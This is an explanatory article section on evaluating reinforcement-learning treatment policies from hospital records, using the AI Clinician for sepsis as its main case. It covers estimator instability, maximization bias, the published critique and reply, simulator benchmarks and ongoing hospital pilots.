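With 1,000 runs, both intervals are narrow and about as reliable as they should be. With 50, both are too wide to be useful, and intervals from the simulated logs also miss the true value far too often. The guarantee for these intervals applies only as the log becomes very large. *PERRY* (2025) describes two ways to build intervals from combined real and synthetic data, which could help when real runs are scarce.

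*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that nearly all interval methods assume the policy is known in advance. A program that learned the policy from the same log may have picked actions that looked good there by luck.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and others published the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of both. The program's training data came from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The program divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains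 that, for each state, the program then chose whichever of 25 dose combinations had the largest estimated value.

Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time, and that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched its suggestions. Neither result came from patients treated on the system's advice. The mortality result is weak evidence even for a retrospective study, because doctors may use unusual doses when a patient is already doing badly.

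Three of the AI Clinician's authors also helped to test how reliable such estimates are. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), they used records of 19,275 sepsis patients, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. They split the data at random 50 times, learned a policy from one part and evaluated it on the other. The results depended heavily on the estimator:

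- Unweighted importance sampling and doubly robust estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100.
- A model learned from the data valued the new policy at about 70. With discounting, saving every patient would be worth only about 50 at the average length of stay, and the doctors' actual results were worth about 30.
- A weighted doubly robust estimator favored the learned policy over the doctors. But random treatment and no treatment at all had similar median values, with large variation.
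- With weighted importance sampling alone, the learned policy's possible advantage disappeared.

The policy also looked suspicious because it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the program had little evidence about how they would do with minimal treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes the same concern from earlier work, that common treatments have consistently low rewards while rare ones can have high but noisy estimated values. Choosing a rare treatment because noise has inflated its estimate is an example of maximization bias, and here it could be fatal. The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the data into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first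 one on only 26% of treatments.

In 2019, Russell Jeter and others published a critique of the AI Clinician. In their partial reproduction, a policy of never giving either drug usually had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that weighted importance sampling evaluates such a policy using only patients who received neither drug, and these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from this bias because it gives more vasopressors on average than doctors do. They also objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

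The reply explains why the estimate for the no-drug policy is wrong, but it doesn't show that the estimate for the AI Clinician is right. Importance sampling always relies on patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would, and those patients may differ in ways that the 750 states don't capture. The AI Clinician's greater use of vasopressors doesn't rule this out.

Komorowski and colleagues offered two further checks. A simulation based on their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' own policy, compared with 22.5% in the data. This match shows that the model reproduces mortality under the doctors' doses, but not that it can predict mortality under other doses. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation. But the weights depend on a patient's whole sequence of decisions. Even if doctors had agreed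 with the AI Clinician half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended dose at all 14 decisions.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate and its confidence interval may be biased, and said that the system was far from ready for clinical use. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes a successor that scored better than both the doctors and the original system under three estimators. Its evaluation limited each run's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, a range so wide that a few patients could still dominate the result. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that agreement between estimators does not justify ignoring the assumptions they share.

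### Measuring the error where the truth is known

Nobody knows the AI Clinician's true value, so these disputes can't establish the size or even the direction of the error in its estimate. A simulator can provide true values for comparison. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) used a simulator based on real sepsis records, with 24 to 160 patients per log, along with three other tasks. The table gives the average absolute error for two of the tasks.

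| Method | Sepsis | Grid navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.467 | 0.98 |
| Model learned from the log | 0.211 | 0.95 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.199 | 1.52 |
| Pretrained network | 0.065 | 0.77 |

Fitted Q-evaluation had more than twice the error of weighted importance sampling on sepsis but less error on the grid, so neither is always the safer choice. Yu and colleagues' method, a network pretrained on thousands of artificial tasks with known values, did best on both. However, much of its accuracy on sepsis came from that pretraining rather than from the patients' records. In a separate test, its error was 0.072 when it used the records and 0.093 when it was trained without them. Using random rewards in the artificial tasks roughly doubled the error. The method therefore depends on artificial tasks that resemble the real one, and that resemblance is hard to confirm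 for a new treatment.

Unlike a simulator, where the reward is known, hospital data requires choosing a reward, and that choice can mislead. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, and one policy's estimated value was 0.0101 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.0002). But the reward depended on disability after three months, and so partly on how ill patients were when they arrived. After Rhee subtracted the outcomes expected from the patients' initial condition, the gain fell to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero.

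Each patient's treatment involved only two decisions, so a long chain of backups can't explain the false gain. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. In the same study, the critic's own estimates from training were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, which is a separate reason not to rely on them. Rhee notes that the 2018 AI Clinician paper didn't report fitted Q-evaluation.

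### Evidence from working hospitals

Later work on the AI Clinician has mostly examined its recommendations and how doctors respond to them. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the system's safety using four clinical hazards. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* (2022) set out a protocol for passively evaluating it in working intensive-care units. A further study, listed with 64 participants in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, runs the system in real time. In its pilot, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors judge whether each suggested dose is appropriate and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. Their answers could expose dangerous advice, but they can't show whether the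 estimated gain in survival is real.

Supervising doctors may not catch every bad recommendation either. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulated intensive-care unit where doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, and sometimes failed to stop unsafe suggestions.

No published trial appears to have compared death rates with and without the AI Clinician. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most evidence on AI for individualizing fluid treatment in sepsis is still retrospective. A randomized trial would need about 8,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20%.
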